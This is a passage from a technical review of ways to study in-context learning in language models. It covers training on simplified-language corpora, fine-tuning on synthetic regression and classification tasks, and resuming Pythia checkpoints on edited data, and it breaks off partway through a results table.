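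The filter changed the mix of sources as well as the vocabulary. Books supplied 51% of the smaller filtered corpus but only 4% of an unfiltered sample of the same size. The filter also cut documents into pieces, which probably removed some of their long-range coherence. Xie and colleagues argue that in-context learning depends on that coherence, so this kind of simplification could weaken the behaviour a testbed is meant to reproduce.

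Muckatira and colleagues trained transformers in 18 sizes, from 1 million to 165 million parameters, on the 2.1 billion filtered tokens, and trained a matching set of models on unfiltered text. They also trained two models, with 100 million and 165 million parameters, on the 22 billion filtered tokens. They tested the models on eight standard benchmarks, both in full and cut down to the questions that used only words from the list.

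On the filtered questions, the 165-million-parameter model trained on 22 billion tokens had an average zero-shot accuracy of 0.64. Pythia-1B, an openly released model about six times as large and trained on ordinary text, averaged 0.62. On the full benchmarks, Pythia-1B scored higher, averaging 0.61 compared with 0.56 for the smaller model.

The smaller model's higher average on filtered questions depends on one benchmark. It was ahead on only two of the eight, COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect, and RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. It led on RTE by 0.79 to 0.50, and without that benchmark Pythia-1B would have the higher average. The filtered RTE set may have had only 14 questions, since the scores of all eight models tested match fractions of 14 (0.79 is 11 out of 14, and 0.50 is 7 out of 14). In that case, the two models' scores differ by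 four questions.

The matched models are better evidence that simplification helps zero-shot performance. At 165 million parameters and 2.1 billion tokens, the model trained on filtered text scored 0.653 on the filtered version of PIQA, a test of practical common sense, against 0.565 for the model trained on unfiltered text. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, it scored 0.398 against 0.372 on the filtered version, but 0.330 against 0.370 on the full version. Training on filtered text made these small models better at questions in simple language and sometimes worse at ordinary ones.

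### Adding examples to the prompt

Muckatira and colleagues count zero-shot ability as in-context learning, and their claim that simplified language brings out in-context learning in small models depends on these zero-shot results. They tested learning from demonstrations separately, on seven of the eight filtered benchmarks. They left out BLiMP, a grammar test, which is why the zero-shot averages below are lower than those above. "Simple" marks their two models trained on 22 billion filtered tokens.

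| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 165 million | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Simple, 100 million | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Demonstrations did not help the models trained on simplified text. The larger model's score fell six points with the first demonstration and another two by the fourth. Muckatira and colleagues conclude that few-shot learning probably needs larger models even when the language is simple, though others consider the structure of the training text more important.

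Part of the drop may be due to the small size of the RTE set. If the model's 0.79 on RTE was partly luck and its accuracy fell to chance when the prompt changed, that alone would lower the seven-benchmark average by about four points. The rest might be due to the unfamiliar format, since a model trained on short pieces of running text has probably seen few lists of questions and answers.

The comparison with Pythia also reveals little about the effect of simplification. Pythia-1B gained only one point from four examples, so these benchmarks barely detect few-shot learning even in an ordinary model of that size. *Small Language Models* (2024), a survey that tested models of around 2 billion parameters or fewer, also found a small gain, with five examples raising average performance by only 2.1% across eight tasks. Scores on PIQA, which is also in Muckatira and colleagues' set, hardly changed,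 and some of the smallest models got worse.

A fair test would compare models of the same size that differ only in whether their training text was simplified. Muckatira and colleagues had such pairs but tested them only zero-shot. Pythia-160M is close in size to their larger model but was trained on a different corpus. The result therefore shows that one simplified-language model failed to learn from up to four demonstrations, but not whether simplifying the text made few-shot learning better or worse.

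### A larger model with elementary-school knowledge

*LittleLearner* contains another few-shot test on simplified language, with a model 30 times as large. Li, Zeller and colleagues built its corpus of 88 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They first discarded pages in which more than 5% of the words are usually learned after age 12. Next, they had a language model grade a sample of pages against US school standards, and trained less compute-intensive classifiers on those grades to sort the rest. Finally, they removed pages with advanced mathematical notation or terms typical of later school years.

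The filter was deliberately strict. On texts of known grade level, it rejected everything above fifth grade, but also about 65% of the elementary-school texts. The resulting 5-billion-parameter model has a visible gap in its knowledge. For instance, it described Schrödinger's cat as "a cat with two faces".

The few-shot test used MathCAMPS, a set of generated maths questions tied to particular school standards. Each prompt contained three worked solutions to problems of the same type, written by hand in the style of a fifth-grader. The examples modestly raised accuracy on elementary-school problems but not on harder ones. They also made the answers shorter and closer in form to the examples. Replacing the examples with a written explanation of the method changed neither the answers nor the accuracy.

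A model trained on simplified text can gain from demonstrations, at least at this size. The gain may not come from pretraining alone, because LittleLearner had also been fine-tuned on about 108,000 maths word problems with worked solutions. Li, Zeller and colleagues describe the few-shot test only for LittleLearner, so it is unclear whether a matching model trained on unfiltered text would have learned more from the same three examples.

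The failure on harder problems resembles that of models trained on GINC when they are tested on concepts outside their training data. But it is weaker evidence, because eighth-grade maths may be too hard for any model of this size to learn from three examples. Testing the model on an arbitrary rule built from elementary-school material, such as an altered form of addition, would separate novelty from difficulty.

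### Rewriting an ordinary corpus

A corpus of children's stories covers only one genre, and filtering a corpus by vocabulary changes its mix of genres. TinyHelen is designed to keep the usual mix. It starts with 100 million tokens sampled in proportions typical of large models' training data (65% web pages and 15% code, with smaller amounts of books, textbooks, encyclopedia articles, conversation and maths). GPT-4 then rewrites nearly all of the sample, apart from the maths, in simple grammar and the 2,000 most common words.

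When rewriting the text, GPT-4 also simplified its content. It replaced people's names with names from a short list, made dates vague unless they mattered, and described unusual objects in everyday terms. A headline about Barry Gibb re-recording the Bee Gees' songs became "Mr. Benjamin and friends are singing old songs again". The finished corpus has 71 million tokens.

Yang, Kindratenko and Zhai trained models with about 14 million parameters on the natural-language part of either the original or the rewritten text. They then fine-tuned each model on a simplified version of GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks. In all four architectures, the models trained on the rewritten text scored higher on average, even though they had seen less text. On a scale where 0 is the worst result on each task and 1 the best, the LLaMA-style transformer averaged 0.68 with the rewritten text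 and 0.56 with the original. GPT-4 had simplified the test questions in the same way as the training text, so part of this advantage may come from the similarity between the two.

They also fine-tuned models to follow instructions. The best one scored 4.1 out of 15 for grammar, coherence and relevance, so it could barely answer simple questions. They tested fine-tuning and instruction-following, but not few-shot prompting. The paired corpora would suit a few-shot test well, because they contain the same documents before and after simplification. However, if a 14-million-parameter model failed to learn from demonstrations, it would be hard to tell why, and the corpus is probably too small to train a much larger model without overfitting.

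### As many words as a child hears

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits the amount of training text because children learn language from far fewer words than models do. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), the organisers estimate that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, and fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. They released a corpus of just under 100 million words and a sample of about 10 million. More than half of the text is transcribed or scripted speech, and film subtitles are the largest single source, at 31%.

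A BabyLM corpus is small but not especially simple. About 40% of it is material written for children or suitable for them, and the rest includes ordinary Wikipedia articles and books from Project Gutenberg. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026), a classifier labelled 3.1% of the sentences toxic, compared with 1.0% in a close copy of BERT's training corpus. BabyLM therefore tests how well models learn from little data, rather than what they learn about a small world, as TinyStories does.

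The 2023 BabyLM challenge scored models on zero-shot grammar tests, on language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning, and on which kinds of generalisation they preferred. The best entries used the LTG-BERT architecture and outperformed Llama 2, a model trained on trillions of words. Like BERT, LTG-BERT learns by filling in words hidden in a text, which suits fine-tuning. The winning entries are not the obvious choice for studying few-shot prompting, though, because it normally uses models that predict the next token.

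*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced BabyLM's fourth edition, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. Two of the current rules, as *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes them, would help a study of in-context learning. Training may cover at most 100 million words, counting repeats, on the small corpus and a billion on the large one, which allows about ten passes over the data. In the first year, repeats did not count towards the limit, and Trhlik and colleagues note that one LTG-BERT model made 1,500 passes and needed about as much computation as BERT itself. Participants must also save checkpoints during training, so a researcher could look for the point at which demonstrations start to help.

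Researchers have already used BabyLM models in place of larger-scale training to study social bias. Trhlik and colleagues applied the same bias-reduction methods to BabyLM models and BERT, then compared the changes in bias and language performance. For a BabyLM model that took about 40 GPU hours to train, the changes had a correlation of 0.981 with BERT's, compared with 0.796 for the model trained for 1,500 passes over its data. They then used the 40-hour model to run experiments on the training data in about 30 hours each instead of more than 500.

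The figure of 0.981 probably overstates the match, because it comes from only a handful of methods and a statistic based on the best-matching combination of the two measures. The procedure is still a good template for studying few-shot learning. A researcher could make the same changes to the demonstrations given to a small model and a standard one, such as randomising the labels or reordering the examples, and check whether accuracy changes in the same way.

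Other researchers have looked inside BabyLM models to study grammar. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) examined how a GPT-2-style model handles sentences like "What did the student read?", where the first word is the object of the verb at the end. They looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that encodes whether such a displaced word is present. They then copied that part of the activity from one sentence into another and checked whether the predicted next word changed accordingly. Their results suggest that questions and a rarer construction ("This robot, the student made") partly share a mechanism, though its strength varied with the words used. Researchers could use similar interventions on the same checkpoints to look for the attention heads that support in-context learning.

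### A few-shot test that small models could take

Searches turned up no study that gives labelled demonstrations to models trained on TinyStories or BabyLM data, or that looks for induction heads in them, though one may exist. This is a surprising gap, given how cheap such models are to train. The released TinyStories models have a context window of 512 tokens, enough for dozens of one-line examples such as:

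```
Lily lost her ball. -> sad
Tom got a big cake. -> happy
The dog ran away. ->
```

An experimenter could randomise the labels, swap "happy" and "sad", or replace them with two nonsense words, which would cover much of the checklist for testbeds. TinyStories has an advantage over web text because a researcher can search the whole corpus for anything that resembles a list of labelled examples and remove it before training. If demonstrations still helped, the model would have to have learned the ability from ordinary stories. If they did not, the next step would be to add a known number of such lists and train again, and also to train a model of the same size on unfiltered text.

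## Fine-tuning pretrained models on synthetic regression and classification

Most models trained on simplified text are probably too small to gain much from demonstrations. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a full pretrained language model and making only the task artificial. The model already has a vocabulary, stored knowledge and some ability to use examples in a prompt. For an artificial task such as fitting a line to pairs of numbers, researchers can compute the best possible prediction and measure how close the model comes to it, which they can't do for the sentiment of a film review. Drawing a new random function for every prompt also makes it very unlikely that the model has memorised the answer.

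Some researchers only prompt a pretrained model with synthetic regression and classification tasks, while others fine-tune it on them first. Fine-tuning makes the experiment more powerful because the experimenter knows exactly which data changed the model's behaviour, but the model may no longer be an ordinary few-shot learner.

### Text or vectors, and which weights to train

A language model can read numbers as text or receive them as vectors. Using text requires no change to the model, but it splits each number into several tokens. In the tokenizer of the Qwen models, −0.1234 takes seven. *MachineLearningLM* therefore rescales each column of a table to whole numbers from 0 to 999, with the column's average at 500 and each standard deviation worth 120. A value one standard deviation above average becomes 620, which takes three tokens. Rescaling uses fewer tokens but obscures what the values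 mean, since an age of 18 no longer appears as 18.

*TART* (Bhatia, Narayan and colleagues, 2023) represents examples as vectors rather than text. Each example takes up two positions, one for the input and one for the label, so a window of 2,048 positions holds 1,024 examples, compared with about ten if each example were 200 tokens of text. The drawback is that a network built this way needs its own input layer and doesn't read words.

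An experimenter can train all the weights or use LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product the model adds to it. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, the thin matrices might be 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Together they have 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as the original matrix. Because the original weights don't change, removing the thin matrices restores the original model exactly.

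The last choice is which predictions count towards the loss. Pretraining counts every token, but the inputs in a synthetic prompt are random, so no model can learn to predict them. The training studies described here all compute the loss only on answers. This uses training time efficiently but makes training less like pretraining, where no tokens are marked as answers.

### One prompt with two sensible answers

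Suppose the prompt contains three pairs and a new input:

```
X: 1, Y: 3
X: 2, Y: 5
X: 4, Y: 8
X: 7, Y:
```

Least squares chooses the line with the smallest total squared error on the three pairs. Its slope is

```
Σ(x − mean x)(y − mean y) / Σ(x − mean x)² = 7.67 / 4.67 = 1.64
```

and the line is y = 1.64x + 1.5, so the answer for 7 is 13. The nearest-neighbour rule instead finds the example with the closest input, which is 4, and copies its output, 8.

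The two answers differ clearly because 7 lies outside the range of the examples. For an input of 3.9, the line gives 7.9 and the nearest neighbour still gives 8, so a test using only inputs close to the examples could hardly distinguish the two methods.

An answer close to 13 would not prove that the model ran least squares either. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained over 30 small transformers from scratch on functions of the form ax + b. In one experiment a, b and x all lay between −5 and 5, so no training output could exceed 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. Prompted with examples of 9x, this model followed the line up to about 30 and then kept answering about 30 for a range of larger inputs, whereas least squares would have continued along the line. Training on a wider range raised this limit but made predictions less accurate for small values.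 A fine-tuned model could have the same weakness, so it should be tested on outputs larger than any in its training.

### Regression and logic without extra training

Pretrained models can already do some of these tasks without fine-tuning, so the effect of fine-tuning has to be measured against that baseline. *From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu, Negru et al., 2024) tested 12 language models on lists of numerical examples written as plain text, with an instruction to output only a number. In one test, each of the 50 examples had three inputs, only one of which affected the output. Over 100 runs, Claude 3 Opus had an average error of 0.14, close to the 0.12 of linear regression. GPT-4's error was 2.26. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, had an error of 5.32.

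A random forest is a fairly weak baseline on this test because it approximates a straight line with a series of steps. Vacareanu and colleagues also ran every standard method with its default settings. Their better evidence comes from functions they invented to reduce the chance that the models had seen them. Eight of the ten best methods on a rising line with two waves added were language models. The language models struggled on functions computed by randomly initialised neural networks, though they generally still beat simple rules such as always predicting the average.

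This pattern suggests that the models' success depends partly on their prior bias toward certain kinds of function. Lines and waves, unlike random networks, are common in textbooks and data. Vacareanu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out that the training data included some test material (contamination).

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, used Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. These functions suit language models because 0 and 1 are ordinary tokens. They included conjunctions, such as "the second bit is 1, the sixth is 0 and the seventh is 1". With up to seven input bits, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B all did at least as well as the nearest-neighbour rule. With 15 bits, GPT-4 still did slightly better than the rule.

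Bhattamishra and colleagues tested only simple families of Boolean functions, such as conjunctions. In a conjunction over seven bits, each bit must be 1, must be 0 or doesn't matter, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible rules. They point out that there are 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of seven bits, far too many to memorise, but a model biased towards conjunctions has far fewer rules to choose between.

Their second experiment used the transformer layers of a pretrained GPT-2 with all weights frozen. They trained only the small networks that replaced its input layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and its output layer, which turns vectors into predictions. The control was a transformer of the same size, set up the same way but with random frozen weights. It hardly beat guessing. The pretrained version did somewhat better than nearest neighbour on conjunctions but fell well short of the near-perfect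 accuracy of transformers trained in full.

They then gave the frozen GPT-2 a task with labels produced by the nearest-neighbour rule. Each prompt had 20 points with random labels, followed by 80 that each took the label of the closest earlier point. GPT-2 learned to predict the 80 labels almost perfectly. Some of its attention heads looked up the label of the closest earlier input, much as an induction head looks up the token that followed an exact match. Since this training didn't change those heads, the mechanism must have come from pretraining on text. But the new input network could arrange the data to suit the heads, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 would use them this way on an ordinary prompt.

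### Functions drawn from a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel determines how strongly two values are related, given the distance between their inputs. A smooth kernel produces functions that curve gently, while a rough kernel produces functions that are jagged at every scale.

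The attraction for a testbed is that, once the kernel is known, the best prediction follows from a formula. With a single example whose output is y₁, the formula is

```
prediction = y₁ · k(distance) / (signal variance + noise variance)
```

where k is the kernel. With more examples, the prediction is a weighted sum of all their outputs.

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, drew 200 functions from each of four such processes, two smooth and two rough, for each number of inputs from one to four. They gave Qwen-3 models up to 49 noisy examples of a function and asked for a best estimate of the output for a new input. They compared the models' error with that of Gaussian process regression, which applies the formula, and with the expected error of the nearest-neighbour rule.

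The Qwen-3 models' errors approached those of the optimal learner as the number of examples grew, and stayed well below the nearest-neighbour error. The versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters did equally well, and both did better than the one with 8 billion. Other model families were weaker. Performance doesn't depend on size alone, since Llama-3.1-70B only occasionally beat the nearest-neighbour rule and the larger of two Mistral models did worse than the smaller one.

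The nearest-neighbour baseline is easier to beat than it looks. Akata and colleagues report a signal variance and a noise variance of 0.001 each, so always predicting zero gives an average error of about 0.036. Copying the nearest example's output also gives at least 0.036, even when the inputs are identical, because the copied output includes noise. Even predicting the true function exactly would give an error of 0.025, because the target is noisy too. Much of the early improvement could therefore come from learning to predict values close to zero. This may also be why the models did as well with four inputs as with one, which Akata and colleagues found impressive.

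They next tested what kind of function the models are biased towards. For each kernel, they computed the distribution of predictions given the same examples the model saw, and measured how probable the model's prediction was under that distribution. For functions with one input, the predictions of every model they analysed were most probable under the rough kernel, even when the true function was smooth.

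Akata and colleagues themselves found a serious problem with this measure. Rough kernels allow a wider range of predictions, so errors reduce the likelihood less. Suppose a model's prediction is 0.3 away from the best answer under both kernels, and the standard deviation is 0.1 under the smooth kernel and 0.3 under the rough one. The log likelihood is then −3.1 under the smooth kernel and −0.2 under the rough one, although the prediction is equally far from both best answers. When they applied the measure to predictions from a Gaussian process with a known smooth kernel, the rough kernel again wrongly scored higher.

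Their correction adds a variance, estimated from the data, to the range under every kernel, which makes the ranges more similar in width. In some cases, the correction made the language models' predictions more probable under smoother kernels. The predictions still fitted best with kernels in which outputs at distant inputs are nearly unrelated, so some preference for less predictable functions may remain, but the evidence that language models expect rough functions is weak.

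### Moving the model's expectations

Akata and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen-3 on smooth functions, using LoRA on a compressed copy of the model. They trained one version with supervised learning on the correct outputs and the other with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model generates several answers to each prompt, and answers closer to the correct value get higher rewards. Training then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely.

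Both methods brought the 8-billion-parameter model's error on new functions closer to the optimum. To test whether its inductive bias had also changed, Akata and colleagues again measured the likelihood of its predictions under the smooth kernel used in training. The table shows the average log likelihood after 2,000 training steps; higher (less negative) values mean a better fit.

| Model and test functions | Before training | Supervised | GRPO |
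|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| 8 billion, rough | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
| 14 billion, smooth | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| 14 billion, rough | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

The problem with wide kernels matters less here because each row compares predictions under one kernel. On smooth functions, both methods shifted the smaller model's predictions towards the training kernel. On rough functions, supervised training made the fit worse in both models, while GRPO improved it. Akata and colleagues read this as a sign that supervised training overfits to the training functions and reinforcement learning generalises better.

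Predictions can become more probable under a kernel just by becoming less erratic, so a better fit doesn't necessarily mean that the model's inductive bias has changed. When Akata and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in the same way, its predictions became more probable under every kernel, which they attribute to reduced noise. Some of the gain in Qwen-3 could have the same cause.

### A separate module for learning from examples

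Bhatia and colleagues started from a practical problem. A language model given examples in its prompt usually does worse than the same model fine-tuned on those examples. They asked whether the model fails to represent the examples well or fails to learn from its representations. To find out, they trained a simple linear classifier on the vectors that the model produces for each example, and split the gap in accuracy into two parts:

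```
fine-tuning − prompting = (fine-tuning − linear classifier)
                        + (linear classifier − prompting)
```

If fine-tuning scores 90%, a classifier trained on the model's vectors scores 86% and prompting scores 70%, then the difference between the classifier and prompting accounts for 16 of the 20 points between fine-tuning and prompting. In experiments with small models, this difference accounted for up to 79% of the gap. The vectors already contained most of the information needed to classify the examples, but the models made poor use of it.

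They therefore trained a separate transformer with 22 million parameters to do the missing step, using no text. Its training resembled that of Garg and colleagues' regression transformer. Each sequence had a new hidden list of 16 weights and up to 256 random inputs, but the task was logistic regression, the two-class counterpart of linear regression. The larger the weighted sum of an input's numbers, the more likely its label is to be 1.

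Bhatia and colleagues ran a language model over the text of each example, compressed its output vector to 16 numbers and passed these to the module with the labels. On 14 two-class text tasks, this raised accuracy by an average of 18.4 points over ordinary prompting, to within 3.1 points of full fine-tuning. The three language models had between 125 and 560 million parameters. The same module also worked with vectors from an image model and a speech model.

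A transformer trained only on a toy regression task can therefore transfer to real data. Bhatia and colleagues explain when it should by proving that its error on real tasks is at most its error on synthetic ones plus two terms, one that shrinks with more synthetic training and one that grows with the distance between the synthetic inputs and the language model's vectors. However, this setup doesn't test few-shot learning in the language model itself, which only represents each example as a vector, while the separate transformer learns the task.

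### Training GPT-Neo on lists of words

An appendix to TART describes an experiment closer to ordinary prompting. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open model with 125 million parameters, on synthetic problems written in words. Each example contains a random selection from a vocabulary of about 30 words, such as "movie", "hate" and "tree", with "null" in place of each missing word. Each word has a hidden random weight, which counts towards the label "positive" when the word is present and against it when the word is missing.

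Suppose there are three words, with weights of 1.2 for "movie", 0.8 for "hate" and −0.1 for "tree". The example "movie hate null" scores 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 2.1 and is almost certainly "positive", while "null null tree" scores −1.2 − 0.8 − 0.1 = −2.1 and is almost certainly "negative". In this problem "hate" is evidence for a positive label, but in the next it may be evidence against one. The usual meanings of the words and labels don't help, so the model has to learn the mapping from the prompt. In Pan and colleagues' terms, the training rewards task learning but not task recognition.

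Training a small model on meaningless word lists can improve its ability to learn from real text. After training on 10,000 batches of four sequences, GPT-Neo did better than ordinary prompting on four of six real datasets, including film reviews, news topics and spam messages. It still trailed models fine-tuned on each dataset by an average of about 17%.

It is less clear what GPT-Neo learned from the fine-tuning. The test prompts had the same "sentence: label" format as the training data, and without fine-tuning, a model of this size may answer poorly because it is strongly biased towards one label, a problem Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. The fine-tuning may have removed that bias without teaching the model much about using examples. Training a second copy on the same word lists with random labels could test this, because it would teach the format and the balance of labels but not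 how to learn a rule. The appendix doesn't include this control.

### Three million synthetic tables

*MachineLearningLM* applies the idea on a much larger scale. It samples about 3 million structural causal models, the same kind of random system that produced PFLM's bytes, and generates a table from each. A table has 5 to 50 feature columns and a label with 2 to 10 possible values. A prompt contains up to 1,024 labelled rows followed by 50 unlabelled ones, and the model must return all 50 labels in a fixed format. Training started from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and took about 300 hours on 40 GPUs.

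The researchers warn that training directly on these tables could make the model collapse. Some random tables contain almost no pattern, and others have one label far more common than the rest, so a model can reduce its loss by always giving the most common label. To prevent this, they first ran a random forest on every table and discarded those on which it did no better than chance. As a warm start, they also kept only the unlabelled rows that the forest classified correctly for the first million tables. The main results do not include a run without this warm start, so the size of its benefit is unclear.

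They tested the model on real tables from areas such as finance, biology and healthcare, with the column names removed. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Labelled rows in the prompt | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | After training | Random forest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51.8 | 58.4 | 59.1 | 57.8 |
| 32 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 68.0 | 60.2 |
| 128 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 74.3 | 61.0 |
| 512 | 60.1 | 75.3 | 77.7 | 62.5 |

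Accuracy kept rising up to 1,024 rows. The advantage over the original model grew from 6.6 points with 8 rows to 15.2 points with 512, so training mainly improved how the model used long lists of examples. The trained model did less well on tasks outside its training range, such as classification with more than ten classes and time-series prediction.

### Revealing an ability or installing one

These gains have two plausible explanations. Pretraining may already have produced a general way to learn from examples, which fine-tuning only makes easier to use with numbers. Or fine-tuning may build a new procedure that has little to do with how the model handles ordinary prompts. The fine-tuned model would be good evidence about few-shot learning in general only if the first explanation is correct.

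The frozen GPT-2 experiment is the best evidence that the ability exists before fine-tuning. It shows that pretraining produced attention heads useful for nearest-neighbour matching, and the control with random weights rules out the trained outer layers as the sole explanation. The success of untrained models on linear functions also supports this view. So does the drop in noise that Akata and colleagues saw in Llama, since a model that already had a suitable method might only need to apply it more consistently.

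The LoRA adapter that *MachineLearningLM* trains for Qwen-2.5-7B is large enough that it could in principle hold a complete new learning algorithm. It has about 20 million parameters, compared with 9.5 million in Garg and colleagues' entire regression transformer and 22 million in Bhatia and colleagues' module.

In *MachineLearningLM*, the results on one real dataset, LED24, suggest that training installed a new ability rather than drawing out an existing one. The task is to recognise digits from the segments of a faulty display, with irrelevant columns mixed in. The original Qwen model's accuracy was 13.1% with 32 labelled rows and 11.7% with 512, close to guessing among ten digits. After training, its accuracy was 15.3% with 32 rows and 48.4% with 512. The original model showed no sign of learning from the extra rows, so if it already had the ability, the prompts did not bring it out. Training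 also needed a warm start and millions of tables, which fits the view that the model was acquiring a new ability.

Training a model on a task doesn't always teach it to do the task, even a simple one. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on parity, where the label depends on whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. With ten bits, two of them relevant, an ordinary neural network reached 100% accuracy after training on 140 examples, while the transformer, given the same number of examples in its prompt, reached 53.7%.

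I think whether fine-tuning teaches the model a new procedure depends on the number of examples. With a handful, much of the gain may come from steadier answers and a familiar format. With hundreds of rows, *MachineLearningLM* probably did teach Qwen a procedure it lacked. Applying the same training to a model with random weights would help separate these explanations, as it did for GPT-2. Another test is to change the format after training, for instance by writing each row as a sentence. A general ability should still work in the new format. Yang and colleagues ran a related test after adding synthetic documents to pretraining data.

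### Ordinary prompting after the training

Training a language model to learn better from tables may make it less representative of how ordinary language models learn from few-shot prompts. Between 8 and 512 rows, the trained Qwen model's accuracy rose by 16.9 points, compared with 4.7 for GPT-5-mini and 1.8 for OpenAI's o3-mini. The trained model's accuracy curve resembles a random forest's more than that of any ordinary language model in the comparison.

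*MachineLearningLM* also reports that changing the order of the examples leaves performance unchanged on average. Ordinary models' performance varies with order, so this would be another departure from the checklist. However, an unchanged average doesn't mean each order gives the same accuracy, since good and bad orders could cancel out. The method also runs the model on each row under five different orders and adds up the probabilities, which hides the variation further. The relevant measure for the checklist is the spread in accuracy between single orders.

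In the synthetic tasks, the examples in the prompt are also the only source of information about the rule, so training always rewards following them. Real models have to weigh examples against prior knowledge. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) describes a way to measure excessive reliance on the prompt, which it calls context addiction. The test compares a model's performance when the prompt supports the correct rule with its performance when the prompt contradicts it. A large gap means that the model follows the prompt even when it should not.

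Of the three training studies, two retested the model on something other than synthetic tasks or tables:

- Akata and colleagues tested their trained models on more functions but report no test of ordinary prompting. They acknowledge that it is unclear how their results carry over to more realistic uses.
- Bhatia and colleagues tested GPT-Neo on real text classification with 18 to 60 examples, which is the most direct retest of few-shot prompting in the group. They measured accuracy with correct labels only.
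- *MachineLearningLM* includes a retest on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The original model scored 73.8% with no examples and 75.8% with 50. The trained one scored 73.2% and 75.4%.

The MMLU scores show that training on tables did little damage to the model's knowledge. They are weaker evidence about few-shot learning, because 50 demonstrations add only about two points for either model, so a model could lose most of its ability to learn from demonstrations and still score well.

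None of the three papers reports what happens with random, flipped or meaningless labels on text after training. The word-list task suggests that GPT-Neo should then rely more on how inputs and labels are paired, so random labels should hurt it more than before, and swapped labels should be more likely to change its answers. This is easy to test on the Qwen model too, because its trained weights are public. An experimenter could give the model the same film reviews with and without the added matrices, and any difference in how it treats the labels would come from training on the synthetic tables.

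## Changing the training data of real models partway through pretraining

Fine-tuning a language model on millions of tables, as in *MachineLearningLM*, may change how it uses its prompt. Researchers can stay closer to real pretraining by changing only a small part of the ordinary text. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) argues for studying real models because findings from synthetic data and toy-sized transformers are hard to apply to them. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) praises controlled pretraining experiments for their simplicity and rigour, but adds that training a model from scratch is often too expensive to justify for a single question about model behaviour.

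Resuming from a checkpoint avoids most of that cost. This became practical for outsiders when some developers began releasing intermediate checkpoints along with the training data. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) published 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, all trained on about 300 billion tokens in a known order. They also retrained the last 7% and 21% of some runs with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced gender bias on a benchmark. With *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 released the data, code and checkpoints for every stage of training and invited outsiders to "intervene at any point".

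### Resuming a run with edited data

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of experiment into a general method. It requires a checkpoint's weights, the optimizer state (the running averages that help set the size of each weight update) and the original data in its original order. Any systematic difference between the runs on the original and edited data then comes from the edit.

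One experiment tested whether models learn facts from documents that mention both halves of the fact, such as "Paris" and "France". The researchers removed these documents from the stretch of training just before the model learned the facts. Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 66 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer, while accuracy on other facts hardly changed. The documents therefore caused some of the learning but not all of it.

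Those experiments used zero-shot questions, while *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data* (2023) used continued pretraining to study few-shot prompting. It selected pretraining text that seemed likely to support in-context learning, trained a model further on it, and compared that model with one trained further on the same amount of randomly chosen text. The selected text helped on four of the six tasks used to select it. The study also tested the models without demonstrations, a control that any study of this kind needs because text can make a model better at a task without making it better at learning from examples.

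### When abilities appear in Pythia

Checkpoints show when an ability develops, so they are useful even without any change to the data. Niu and colleagues gave Pythia models six tasks, with 1,000 prompts each. Four of the tasks consist of random tokens, so the models can't have memorised the answers. In the simplest, the prompt contains a random sequence, a target token, some unrelated tokens and then the same sequence again, and the model must produce the target. This is the pattern that induction heads complete. The table gives accuracy in percent for three Pythia models and one newer model.

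| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a repeated sequence | 51.8 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| The same, with ten random tokens inserted in each copy | 8.7 | 45.2 | 70.7 | 93.7 |
| Repeat the second of four words | 2.8 | 12.8 | 22.4 | 40.0 |
| Repeat the last of four words | 16.2 | 62.6 | 90.1 | 99.1 |

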